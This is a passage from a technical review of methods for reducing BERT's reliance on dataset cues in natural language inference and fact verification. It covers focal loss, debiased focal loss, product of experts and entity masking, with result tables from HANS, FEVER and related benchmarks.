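The proof does not cover focal loss directly, because focal loss weights shrink to zero as p approaches 1, but for linear classifiers the earlier argument about fading weights gives the same result. When p is close to 1, −ln p is close to 1 − p, so focal loss is roughly (1 − p)^(γ + 1). For an example at distance d from the boundary, this is roughly e^(−(γ + 1) × s × d), which is the cross-entropy of a classifier with larger parameters. The boundary therefore approaches the same maximum-margin solution. As with fixed weights, any benefit depends on training ending long before that point, as it normally does when people fine-tune BERT.

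### The test on natural language inference

Rajič and colleagues trained BERT and InferSent on SNLI and on MNLI. They tried six values of γ, kept all other settings fixed and ran every combination five times. Besides the ordinary test sets, they used HANS and the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI. These are the averages for BERT trained on MNLI, with the HANS score also split by the correct label:

| γ | MNLI test set | Hard subset | HANS | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
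|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 83.8% | 76.1% | 52.2% | 99.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 76.1% | 52.8% | 99.4% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 83.7% | 75.8% | 53.6% | 99.2% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 54.9% | 98.6% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 92.0% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 73.5% | 56.2% | 19.8% | 92.7% |

With γ = 5, BERT gained 7.3 points on HANS, more than twice the standard deviation between runs. Its accuracy rose 22 points on the non-entailments and fell less than eight points on the entailments, so it became somewhat better at telling the two apart. It still got nearly three quarters of the non-entailments wrong.

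Focal loss did not help on the hard subset, where accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 on the full test set. If it had made BERT rely less on cues in the hypothesis, accuracy should have fallen less on the hard subset than on the full test set, or even risen.

With γ = 10, BERT's answers on HANS reversed, which the overall score does not show. It answered "non-entailment" to most pairs, whatever the correct label, so it got 93% of the non-entailment pairs right but only 20% of the entailment pairs. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that when γ is 7 or more, the gradient almost vanishes once p reaches about 0.5, so training stalls while the predictions are still ambiguous. With γ = 10, the gradient at p = 0.5 is less than 1% of its value under cross-entropy. Small differences can then change many answers at once. The conversion from three labels to two may add to this. If it adds up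 the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction", a model that gives "entailment" a probability of 0.45 counts as answering "non-entailment" even when "entailment" is its most probable label.

The other combinations follow the same pattern. Each cell gives accuracy with cross-entropy, then with γ = 5:

| Model and training set | Test set | Hard subset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 83.8% → 82.7% | 76.1% → 74.4% | 52.2% → 59.5% |
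| BERT, SNLI | 90.3% → 89.1% | 79.7% → 77.5% | 58.1% → 63.3% |
| InferSent, MNLI | 69.5% → 67.5% | 55.9% → 53.5% | 50.7% → 53.2% |
| InferSent, SNLI | 83.8% → 81.4% | 84.8% → 82.6% | 50.6% → 52.5% |

InferSent's small gains on HANS mostly reflect a change in how often it predicted "entailment". With MNLI as the training set, its accuracy rose 27 points on non-entailments but fell 22 points on entailments. A model that switched some of its answers at random would show a similar pattern. InferSent also scores higher on the hard subset of SNLI than on the full test set. This result looks wrong, and the subset may not have been hard for InferSent.

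BERT's gain is also less certain than the averages suggest. Without early stopping, the best focal loss setting beat cross-entropy on HANS by only half a point.

### Why 1,000 added examples reversed the result

Rajič and colleagues then added a few examples from the HANS training set to MNLI and trained BERT again. The table gives its accuracy on HANS:

| γ | No added examples | 100 added | 1,000 added |
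|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 52.2% | 60.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 60.7% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 57.2% | 82.7% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 61.5% | 67.6% |

A larger γ helped with no added examples but did harm with 1,000. In the latter case, the model with γ = 5 classified only 48% of the non-entailments correctly, half as many as the model trained with cross-entropy.

The small number of counterexamples probably explains much of the reversal. MNLI has roughly 250, or one pair in 1,700, which is too few varied sentences to teach a model much about syntax, even with extra emphasis. Focal loss more likely produced the original gain by making BERT less certain that shared words mean entailment, which was enough to change some answers. Rajič and colleagues likewise describe the effect as regularisation.

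With cross-entropy, the 1,000 added examples kept influencing BERT until it had learned from them. With γ = 5, an example's gradient falls to 14% of its cross-entropy value at p = 0.5 and to 5% at p = 0.6. The added examples therefore lost most of their influence when BERT was only just getting them right. They also competed with the MNLI pairs that stayed hard for other reasons, which would number about 4,000 if they made up only 1% of the training pairs.

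The column for 100 added examples may be the most useful to anyone who already knows the cue. With plain cross-entropy, those examples raised the HANS score to 60.8%, slightly above the best result for focal loss alone, and left MNLI test accuracy almost unchanged at 83.6%. However, the HANS score varied by six points between runs, and the added examples use the same kinds of sentence templates as HANS, which BERT can learn.

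### Mislabelled and ambiguous texts

An example can have a low p because it contradicts a cue, because its label is wrong, because people would disagree about the answer, or because the text is difficult. Focal loss treats all of these cases alike. Lin and colleagues point out that it does the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of outliers in case they are errors.

For example, suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 examples, 18 of which are mislabelled. This is about the error rate that Thorne and colleagues found in FEVER. The mislabelled examples push the model towards wrong answers. They supply 14% of the total gradient magnitude under cross-entropy, 87% under focal loss with γ = 2, and more than 99.9% with γ = 5.

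The experimental evidence comes from images and methods related to focal loss. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, deliberately mislabelled some training images and tested three defences that emphasise examples a biased model gets wrong, including Just Train Twice. All three fell below ordinary training as the share of wrong labels grew, because they gave similar scores to counterexamples and mislabelled images. Removing suspicious labels first did not solve the problem, since the standard cleaning methods also removed the counterexamples.

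Their own solution ignores the given labels when choosing which examples to emphasise. It trains a deliberately biased model and favours images for which that model spreads its probability over several labels. A mislabelled image that follows the cue still gets a confident prediction, so it receives little emphasis. The method then uses a training procedure that tolerates wrong labels. On coloured digits with 1% counterexamples and 10% wrong labels, accuracy on a test set without the colour cue rose from 39% to 92%. Focal loss lacks this protection because p is always the probability of the given label.

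In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), 1% random labels caused one method that emphasises hard examples to collapse after a few steps, while all the others tolerated the noise. Without a comparable experiment on text, it is hard to say how much noise focal loss can tolerate, but a larger γ increases the risk.

### Less confident predictions

The toy classifier gave "refuted" a probability of 0.69 when 90% of the claims with the phrase were refuted. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that a classifier that minimises focal loss is always underconfident in this way when its highest probability is between 0.5 and 1. It can also be overconfident when there are many labels and its highest probability is low. They derived a correction that divides each probability by g(p, γ) and rescales the results to add up to one. In the toy example, this changes 0.69 to 0.9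 without changing the predicted label.

This matters whenever people act on the probability itself. A moderation system might remove a comment automatically only if the probability of "toxic" exceeds 0.8 and send the rest to human reviewers. If its developers switched to focal loss and kept the threshold, the reviewers could get far more work even if the predicted labels stayed the same.

In practice, focal loss can also make probabilities more accurate. Large networks trained with cross-entropy are often overconfident, because training continues to raise p after the model has classified every training example correctly. Focal loss weakens that pressure. Mukhoti and colleagues measured the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It usually fell sharply on images, but their two text datasets gave opposite results:

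| Dataset and loss | Wrong labels | Calibration error | Calibration error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, cross-entropy | 26.7% | 17.9% | 2.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups, focal loss (γ = 3) | 29.3% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Film reviews, cross-entropy | 12.9% | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Film reviews, focal loss (γ = 3) | 12.2% | 16.1% | 1.8% |

On the newsgroup posts, cross-entropy produced a very overconfident model, and focal loss offset part of the error. On the film reviews, the cross-entropy model was only mildly overconfident, and focal loss made it clearly underconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's scores by a constant chosen on validation data, removed most of the error in all four cases. It is a safer way to correct confidence than a new loss because it never changes the predicted label. Both text models used architectures older than BERT.

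*Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) tries to reduce underconfidence during training by also encouraging a larger gap between the probabilities of the correct label and a competing one.

### Text classification results from 2026

Researchers still use focal loss for text, mostly to handle rare labels. *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities* (2026) combines it with class weights to grade the language level of texts. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) includes a version that adapts the focusing to class frequencies, so γ needs less tuning.

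Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, provide a direct comparison. They trained BERT on about 12,000 tweets for three tasks and ran each combination three times. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

| Task | Cross-entropy | Class weights | Class weights and focal loss (γ = 2) |
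|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| Aimed at a target or not | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.596 |
| Individual, group or other target | 0.547 | 0.559 | 0.568 |

Ren and colleagues added focal loss to the class weights, which they kept at full strength. The score fell on two tasks and rose on the third, always by a point or less. Standard deviations between runs reached 2.4 points, so these differences could easily be chance. Milder weights might have worked better, since in object detection the best weights for the rare class became smaller as γ grew.

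The gain was equally small in *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026), which trained models to find names in many languages. The best focal loss setting had an F1 score of 0.585, compared with 0.575 for cross-entropy. Other losses may suit rare labels better. Henning and colleagues report that dice loss, which approximates the F1 score, outperformed focal loss on several language tasks.

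*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) reported much larger effects. It trained two models on only 165 documents to assign any of 64 labels to patents. Replacing cross-entropy with focal loss (γ = 2) raised the F1 score of a BERT model for patents from 0.120 to 0.483, but lowered that of the newer ModernBERT from 0.314 to 0.074. Part of ModernBERT's drop was due to a numerical problem. A more precise calculation raised its focal loss score to 0.199, still well below its score with cross-entropy.

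Focal loss improved the patent model less than repeating the same 165 documents many times with ordinary cross-entropy, which raised its score to 0.678. Repetition adds no information, so the original model had probably trained for too few steps, and focal loss only partly compensated for that.

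## Letting a bias-only model set the weights

Focal loss weights each example using the predictions of the model being trained, so any text that is hard for this model gets more weight, and the emphasis on counterexamples fades once the model classifies them correctly. Several methods from 2019 instead set the weights with a second classifier that is given only the cue. The input to this bias-only model might be the claim without the evidence, or a few numbers measuring how many words two sentences share. If it gives the correct label a high probability, the example counts for less in the main model's training.

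This method doesn't require listing phrases or labelling groups, but practitioners must choose what information the bias-only model receives. Labelling errors remain a problem because mislabelled examples can still get large weights.

### Debiased focal loss and product of experts

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, proposed two ways of using the bias-only model. Debiased focal loss keeps the form of focal loss but replaces the probability in the discount:

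DFL = −(1 − b)^γ × ln p

Here b and p are the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model, respectively, assign to the correct label. Their standard setting was γ = 2. Unlike the factor in ordinary focal loss, (1 − b)^γ does not depend on p, so it acts as a plain weight. Each example pushes the main model's score towards the example's label with strength (1 − b)^γ × (1 − p).

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for every label k and rescales the results to add up to one:

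c_k = (b_k × p_k) / Σ_j (b_j × p_j)

The loss is −ln c, where c is the combined probability of the correct label, and training updates only the main model. The gradient with respect to the main model's score for the correct label has magnitude 1 − c, the same as in cross-entropy but with c in place of the main model's own probability p. After training, the main model classifies texts without the bias-only model.

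Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, who developed the same product independently, justify it with Bayes' rule. Suppose that, once the label is known, the cue gives no information about the rest of the text. Then

P(label | text) ∝ P(label | rest of the text) × P(label | cue) / P(label)

If the labels are equally common, the last factor is constant and drops out. The bias-only model supplies the probability of each label given the cue, so the main model only has to learn the probability given everything else.

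### Two toy examples

Take two claims from the toy set that both contain "did not", one refuted and one supported. A bias-only model that sees only whether the phrase is present gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9, so it is right about the first claim and wrong about the second. Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label a probability of 0.5. The two claims then push its score with these forces:

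| Loss | Refuted claim (b = 0.9) | Supported claim (b = 0.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 81 |
| Product of experts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The toy set has 36 refuted claims and four supported ones that contain "did not". Their total forces are equal both with γ = 1, where 36 × 0.05 = 4 × 0.45, and with product of experts, where 36 × 0.1 = 4 × 0.9. The forces therefore cancel, and the phrase does not push the main model's prediction away from 0.5. The same holds for the 60 claims without the phrase. Just Train Twice could not balance the claims with and without the phrase at the same time.

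With γ = 2, the four supported claims have nine times the total weight of the 36 refuted ones. Their gradients cancel only when the main model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.1, so the phrase now predicts "supported" instead.

Clark and colleagues used the case γ = 1 as a simple baseline, giving each example a weight of 1 − b. They trained the bias-only model first and then froze it, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both models at once and blocked the bias-only model's loss from changing any part the two share.

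The methods differ more once the main model has learned the supported claim and gives its label a probability of 0.9. Ordinary focal loss with γ = 2 would cut the claim's gradient to 3% of its cross-entropy value, while debiased focal loss keeps it at 81%. Product of experts combines the main model's 0.9 with the bias-only model's 0.1 to give 0.5, so the claim's gradient has a magnitude of 0.5, five times its cross-entropy value.

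### When the bias-only model misleads

Setting γ = 1 balances the labels exactly only when there are two. The phrase from the section on reweighting appears in 83 refuted claims, ten supported ones and seven that lack enough information. For that phrase, γ = 1 lowers the weighted share of "refutes" from 83% to 48%, and γ = 2 lowers it to 14%. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also describes a weight of 1/b, which balances any number of labels and would give each of these three a total weight of 100.

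Clark and colleagues demonstrated two failures by adding artificial cues to MNLI. They put "0", "1" or "2" in front of each hypothesis and gave the bias-only model nothing else. In the test data, the number was random:

| Artificial cue in the training data | Cross-entropy | Weight of 1 − b | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number names the correct label 80% of the time | 69.4% | 75.4% | 76.3% |
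| The number names the correct label only 3% of the time | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.3% |
| A second number shows whether the first is reliable | 63.2% | 69.8% | 71.9% |

Training with a random number gave about 79%, the most any correction could be expected to achieve. In the second row, the cue rules out one label but leaves the other two equally likely. The bias-only model therefore gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 in almost every case, so the weights are nearly uniform. Product of experts avoids this problem because it uses the probabilities of all three labels.

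In the third row, the cue is no longer independent of the rest of the text. The main model could predict from the second number when the bias-only model would be wrong, and it learned to cancel out the error. On test examples where the first number was unreliable, it gave the label indicated by that number an average probability of 22.5%, compared with a neutral 33%. Adding a learned exponent that sets the bias-only model's influence for each text raised accuracy to 75.8%. On real data, the exponent tended towards zero, which switched the correction off. A penalty against this helped, but Clark and colleagues chose its strength using the test data.

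Inaccurate probabilities do similar damage. If the bias-only model gives "refuted" 0.99 in the toy set instead of 0.9, the combined probability is still 0.9, but the main model gives "refuted" only 0.08 to offset the excess. If the bias-only model gives 0.7, the main model ends at 0.79 and still relies on most of the cue. Xiong and colleagues proved for two equally common labels that, once the error in these probabilities passes a threshold, the correction gets worse as the error grows. They found substantial errors in the probabilities from typical bias-only models for MNLI and FEVER. Correcting the probabilities first, for example with temperature scaling, consistently improved accuracy on the hard tests.

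Weights from a bias-only model can't correct for a cue without counterexamples either. A bias-only model that reads whole claims would learn that every claim about Ana Ruiz is refuted, so those eight claims would get almost no weight, almost as if subsampling had dropped them. He, Zha and Wang (2019) describe the extreme case in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. If a cue predicts the label perfectly in every training example, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing.

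### Results with BERT

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a claim-only model for FEVER and a hypothesis-only model for SNLI. For HANS, the bias-only model received features such as whether all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and whether they form an unbroken run there. With BERT as the main model, they obtained these results:

| Training set and hard test | Loss | Ordinary test | Hard test | Gain on hard test |
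|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Symmetric set | Cross-entropy | 86.0% | 56.5% | |
| | Debiased focal loss | 83.1% | 64.0% | +7.5 |
| | Product of experts | 86.5% | 66.3% | +9.8 |
| SNLI, hard subset | Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 80.5% | |
| | Debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% | +2.5 |
| | Product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | +1.6 |
| MNLI, HANS | Cross-entropy | 84.5% | 61.9% | |
| | Debiased focal loss | 84.0% | 69.3% | +7.4 |
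| | Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% | +4.4 |

On the Symmetric set, both methods beat the 61.6% that Schuster and colleagues reached by balancing phrases. This makes sense because a claim-only model can also pick up cues that balancing single phrases misses. Some of the gain may also come from correcting for class imbalance. Supported claims make up more than half of the FEVER training set, and because a claim-only model learns this, both methods correct for it. That would help on the Symmetric set, where supported and refuted pairs are equally common. It could also explain why product of experts did not lower accuracy on the development set, where only a third of claims are supported.

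The benefit of the bias-only model is clearest on SNLI. Ordinary focal loss with γ = 5 had lowered BERT's accuracy on the hard subset by 2.2 points, whereas both new methods raised it. The benefit is less clear on HANS, where Rajič and colleagues gained 7.3 points with focal loss alone, although from a lower baseline. The two gains also follow a similar pattern. Debiased focal loss raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments from 25% to 49% but lowered it on the entailments from 98% to 90%. In the experiments of Clark and colleagues, weighting with γ = 1 did about as well on HANS, at 69.2%. A larger γ scored higher, but only after tuning on HANS itself.

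A later replication confirmed the gains on FEVER but not all of those on HANS. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, ran the original code with six random seeds:

| Loss | FEVER, ordinary | FEVER Symmetric | MNLI, ordinary | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.2% | 56.5% | 84.7% | 62.9% |
| Debiased focal loss | 80.5% | 65.1% | 83.9% | 66.1% |
| Product of experts | 84.4% | 64.3% | 84.1% | 63.6% |

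The gain on HANS shrank from 7.4 to 3.3 points for debiased focal loss and from 4.4 to 0.8 points for product of experts. Standard deviations across runs were two to three points. Other implementations did better, and Ravuru and Srivastava gained more than 12 points on HANS with a variant of product of experts.

Modarressi and colleagues also argue that the discount can waste useful examples, because the main model may reach the right answer by comparing the two texts even when a bias-only model also gets it right. They therefore reduced the discount when the two models' predictions depended on different words. Accuracy on the Symmetric set rose from 65.2% to 67.0%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

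### The cost for a weaker main model

BERT lost about one point on the ordinary SNLI test set with debiased focal loss. InferSent, which lacks BERT's extensive pretraining, lost more than ten:

| Loss for InferSent | SNLI test set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.2% | 68.9% |
| Debiased focal loss | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| Product of experts | 80.4% | 73.7% |

About a third of the SNLI test set is hard, so InferSent's accuracy on the easy examples must have fallen from roughly 92% to 74% with debiased focal loss. Product of experts improved accuracy slightly more on the hard examples and reduced it less than half as much on the easy ones.

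The likely reason is too little training signal. When the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, debiased focal loss with γ = 2 reduces the example to 1% of its normal weight, and easy examples make up most of SNLI. BERT has already learned a lot about English in pretraining and can learn the task from the remaining examples, while InferSent has to learn much more from the training set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that InferSent's accuracy on the ordinary test set fell steadily as γ increased, while its accuracy on the hard subset rose over a wide range of γ values.

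He, Zha and Wang show how the cost also depends on what the bias-only model can see. They trained BERT and ESIM on SNLI with a method equivalent to product of experts:

| Bias-only model | Its own accuracy | BERT | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| Words of both sentences, without their order | 81.2% | 84.7% | 62.3% |

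The words of both sentences contain much of the information a classifier legitimately needs, such as whether one mentions a dog and the other a cat. A bias-only model that uses this information makes the main model less likely to learn it. Dropping the examples that the bias-only model gets right did more harm than discounting them. With the hypothesis-only model, dropping them reduced BERT's accuracy to 71.2%.

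### Correcting several cues together

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested whether correcting for hypothesis wording also protects against reliance on shared words, and the reverse, and then corrected for both at once. For product of experts, they multiplied the predictions of all three models. For debiased focal loss, they averaged the outputs of the two bias-only models before calculating the discount. The hard subset here comes from the mismatched part of MNLI:

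| Cue corrected | Loss | Hard subset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | 77.55% | 61.88% |
| Hypothesis wording | Product of experts | 79.23% | 60.43% |
| Hypothesis wording | Debiased focal loss | 78.92% | 60.63% |
| Shared words | Product of experts | 77.90% | 66.31% |
| Shared words | Debiased focal loss | 77.66% | 69.26% |
| Both | Product of experts | 78.61% | 68.04% |
| Both | Debiased focal loss | 78.36% | 69.10% |

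Correcting for hypothesis wording did not help on HANS, where scores fell by 1.2 to 1.5 points, a drop within the variation between runs. Correcting for shared words did little for the hard subset. Correcting for both kept about 60% of the gain on the hard subset and essentially all of the gain on HANS.

Averaging bias-only models, unlike multiplying them, lets an uninformative model dilute a confident one. Suppose one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and the other has no information and gives each of the three labels one third. Multiplying by equal probabilities leaves the first model's prediction unchanged. Averaging the outputs lowers the 0.9 to about 0.68, which raises the example's weight from 0.01 to 0.10. The HANS scores suggest that this mattered little with two cues, but the dilution would grow with each additional cue.

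Protection may not always be this specific. When He, Zha and Wang corrected BERT with a hypothesis-only model, its F1 score for non-entailment rose on all three parts of HANS, from 8 to 80 on the lexical overlap part. They trained the corrected model for eight passes instead of four, which may have contributed, and they did not report how much the results varied between runs. Correcting for shared words still worked better on the other two parts, so it is still safer to choose a bias-only model that matches the cue.

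That choice requires knowing the cue. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DBR* that people can identify only a limited number of cues, so a model can still rely on others. One answer is to use a very small language model that receives the full input, assuming it will learn mainly cues. Modarressi and colleagues used such a model in a product of experts and measured 68.0% on HANS, but accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by 3.6 points.

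### Corrected models can encode the cue more clearly

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found, in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, that a model that stops relying on a cue often still encodes it. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect cues from the vector that BERT computes for each pair of texts just before classification. One probe was trained to detect 27 negative words in the hypothesis or claim, and another to detect hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise.

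They measured how easily the probe could read the cue by its compression. This is the number of bits needed to send the answers without the vectors, divided by the number needed with them. A value of 1 means that the vectors are of no use, and higher values mean that the cue is easier to read. For word overlap on MNLI, they obtained these averages over five runs:

| Model | Compression | Accuracy on HANS non-entailments with lexical overlap |
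|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | |
| Cross-entropy | 3.2 | 39% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.0 | 67% |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the cue easier to read, and both corrections made it easier still. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 in debiased focal loss strengthened the effect. Across models, gains on the hard test correlated positively with compression in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively in the other. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, so none would be statistically significant by itself. For negation on FEVER, compression rose only slightly, from 2.97 to 3.04 with debiased focal loss and to 3.00 with product of experts.

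A probe shows what information a vector contains, not whether the classifier uses it, so the finding does not mean that the corrected models' predictions are more biased. A network may even have to detect shared words in order to rely on them less. The toy set suggests one reason. With γ = 2, the main model does best by treating "did not" as a sign of the opposite label, which requires detecting the phrase. A larger γ increases the benefit of doing this, which would fit the results.

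These methods therefore do not reliably erase a cue. The cue is still available if someone trains a new final layer on biased data or reuses the network for another task. Mendelson and Belinkov consider this especially worrying if it also happens with social biases.

A later experiment on social bias found the opposite. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) classified the sentiment of tweets and used debiased focal loss to give less weight to tweets whose dialect a second classifier could recognise from BERT's internal vectors. The gap between dialects in the share of tweets correctly recognised fell from 0.267 to 0.124, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.2%. As γ increased, the dialect became harder to recognise from the vectors. They suggest that the results may differ from earlier ones because their second classifier predicted the dialect, whereas the earlier bias-only models used cues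 to predict the label of the main task.

### A product of experts in name only

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-Small on SNLI and reports that reliance on cues fell at almost no cost in accuracy. Despite the title, the method never multiplies two models' predictions. It gives each example a weight of

1 / (m^λ + ε)

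where m is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to any label, λ is 1.5, and ε is a small constant. It then divides the weights by their average.

The weight doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis-only model is right. In the toy set, a model given only "did not" is 90% confident about all 40 claims with the phrase, so the 36 refuted claims and the four counterexamples all get a weight of 1.17, and "refuted" still makes up 90% of their total weight. Using b instead of m, with an exponent of 1, would give the refuted claims a weight of 1.1 and the counterexamples a weight of 10. Mathew's version reduces the influence of all claims with a strong cue, including the counterexamples that could correct the classifier's reliance on it.

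The reported numbers raise further doubts. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the main results. Both are well below the 67.0% that Gururangan and colleagues got from fastText, which suggests that the bias-only model was poorly trained. The listed weights do not match the formula. They differ by a factor of ten between examples with confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, but the formula allows a factor of at most 3.7. The abstract says λ = 1.5 came from an ablation, an experiment that varies one setting at a time, but the caption of the corresponding figure describes that experiment as simulated.

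The main evidence is that the trained model agreed with the hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of the test examples, down from 49.85% with standard training, while accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%. But agreement also includes cases where both models are right. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as that model is correct, which is 45.8% of the time by the lower figure. The higher figure, 57.7%, cannot be the accuracy of the same hypothesis-only model, because a classifier that is wrong on 10.9% of the examples would agree with a model that is right on 57.7% of them at least 46.8% of the time, which is more than the 45.0% reported.

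Mathew did not test on HANS or the hard subset of SNLI. On 150 SNLI test examples with a negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples.

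## Masking names in claim and evidence pairs

Entity masking removes names from the text, so it works even for a name like Ana Ruiz, which has no counterexamples. But in fact verification, a classifier still has to determine whether the claim and the evidence are about the same person, and simply deleting names also removes the information it needs to do this.

### The procedure

A named entity recogniser, a program that finds names in a text and assigns each one a type such as person or organisation, first processes the claim and the evidence. Many recognisers also mark dates and numbers. A fixed rule then replaces everything the recogniser found. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, compared four such rules. Here they are applied to a claim about the Airbus A380, with the evidence shortened:

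| Replacement | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service. | The A380 … entered commercial service on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines. |
| Deletion | With, the entered commercial service. | The A380 … entered commercial service on with. |
| Type tags | With organization, the miscellaneous entered commercial service. | The A380 … entered commercial service on date with organization. |
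| Numbered tags | With organization-c1, the misc-c1 entered commercial service. | The A380 … entered commercial service on date-e2 with organization-c1. |
| Numbered tags and sense tags | With organization-c1, the artifact-c1 motion-c1 commercial act-c1. | The A380 … motion-c1 commercial act-c1 on (three date tags) with organization-c1. |

In a numbered tag, "c" means the entity first appears in the claim, and "e" means it appears only in the evidence. Singapore Airlines is the first organisation in the claim, so it becomes "organization-c1" in both the claim and the evidence. The date of entry into service is "date-e2" because the omitted part of the evidence contains an earlier date. Sense tags also replace common words with broad categories, such as motion for "entered".

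The recogniser also made an error in this example, finding "Airbus A380" in the claim but missing "A380" in the evidence. After masking, the claim refers to "misc-c1" while the evidence still refers to "A380", so the pair no longer shows that these are the same aircraft.

The classifier also needs a starting representation for each new tag. Suntwal and colleagues added a little random noise to the list of numbers that represents the ordinary word, such as "organization", so tags of the same type start out similar but distinguishable.

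Test texts have to go through the same recogniser and the same masking rule as the training texts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained on masked text from the beginning scored 93.8 on FEVER with masked test claims but 89.6 with the original names.

### Transfer between FEVER and the Fake News Challenge

Suntwal and colleagues used Decomposable Attention, a small network from 2016 that matches words in one text with words in the other. They trained it on FEVER and tested it on the Fake News Challenge (FNC), then did the reverse.

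The two datasets have different labels. "Supports" and "refutes" correspond to "agree" and "disagree", but FEVER's third label, for claims without enough information, has to cover both "discuss" and "unrelated". For training on FEVER, the team used "discuss" when the evidence came from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim and "unrelated" when it was a random sentence. For training on FNC, they merged the two labels. These are the results, with the training set named first:

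| Replacement | FEVER → FEVER | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FNC | FNC → FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 48.9% | 69.0% | 41.2% |
| Deletion | 75.3% | 40.2% | 66.5% | 33.3% |
| Type tags | 76.2% | 46.3% | 69.4% | 35.7% |
| Numbered tags | 82.3% | 53.6% | 65.9% | 46.5% |
| Numbered tags and sense tags | 75.3% | 46.7% | 45.5% | 51.8% |

Numbered tags improved transfer between FEVER and FNC by about five points in both directions, but lowered in-domain scores by one point on FEVER and three on FNC. Adding sense tags gave the best transfer from FNC to FEVER, but accuracy on FNC fell by more than 23 points. When FEVER was the training set, adding sense tags eliminated the gain from numbered tags. Suntwal and colleagues suggest that sense tags may be easier to learn from in FNC because its evidence texts are longer.

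The figures in the FNC columns are probably scores on the challenge's official metric, although the table labels all its figures as accuracies. The paper's introduction describes the 4.7-point gain as a gain in "FNC score", which is that metric. About 73% of the pairs are unrelated, so if the figures were accuracies, always answering "unrelated" would beat every one of them, including those of classifiers trained on FNC. The official metric gives a quarter of a point for recognising an unrelated pair and a full point for the right label on a related one. Under it, always answering "unrelated" would score about 40%, roughly the result for deletion, and 53.6% would be a real but modest improvement on that.

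The FEVER columns are clearer. The three labels are equally common in the development set, so the 33.3% for deletion is what a classifier would get by giving every pair the same label. Even the best transfer result, 51.8%, is far too low for practical use.

Suntwal and colleagues reported different numbers in an earlier, shorter version of the paper, where numbered tags raised the result on FNC from 40.5% to 52.6%. The four rows that appear in both versions rank in the same order, which suggests that the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gain.

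### Why marking overlap matters more than hiding the name

Plain type tags hide names as thoroughly as numbered tags do, but transfer was worse with them than with no masking. The improvement from numbered tags therefore came entirely from the numbering, which added 7.3 points on FNC and 10.8 on FEVER over plain type tags.

Suppose the claim had named Emirates instead of Singapore Airlines, so that the evidence no longer supported it. With type tags, the true and false claims would both read "With organization, the miscellaneous entered commercial service", and the evidence would also be the same, so no classifier could tell the two pairs apart. With numbered tags, the airline in the evidence would become "organization-e1", which doesn't match "organization-c1" in the claim. Such cases are common in FEVER because annotators created many of its claims by swapping one entity for another.

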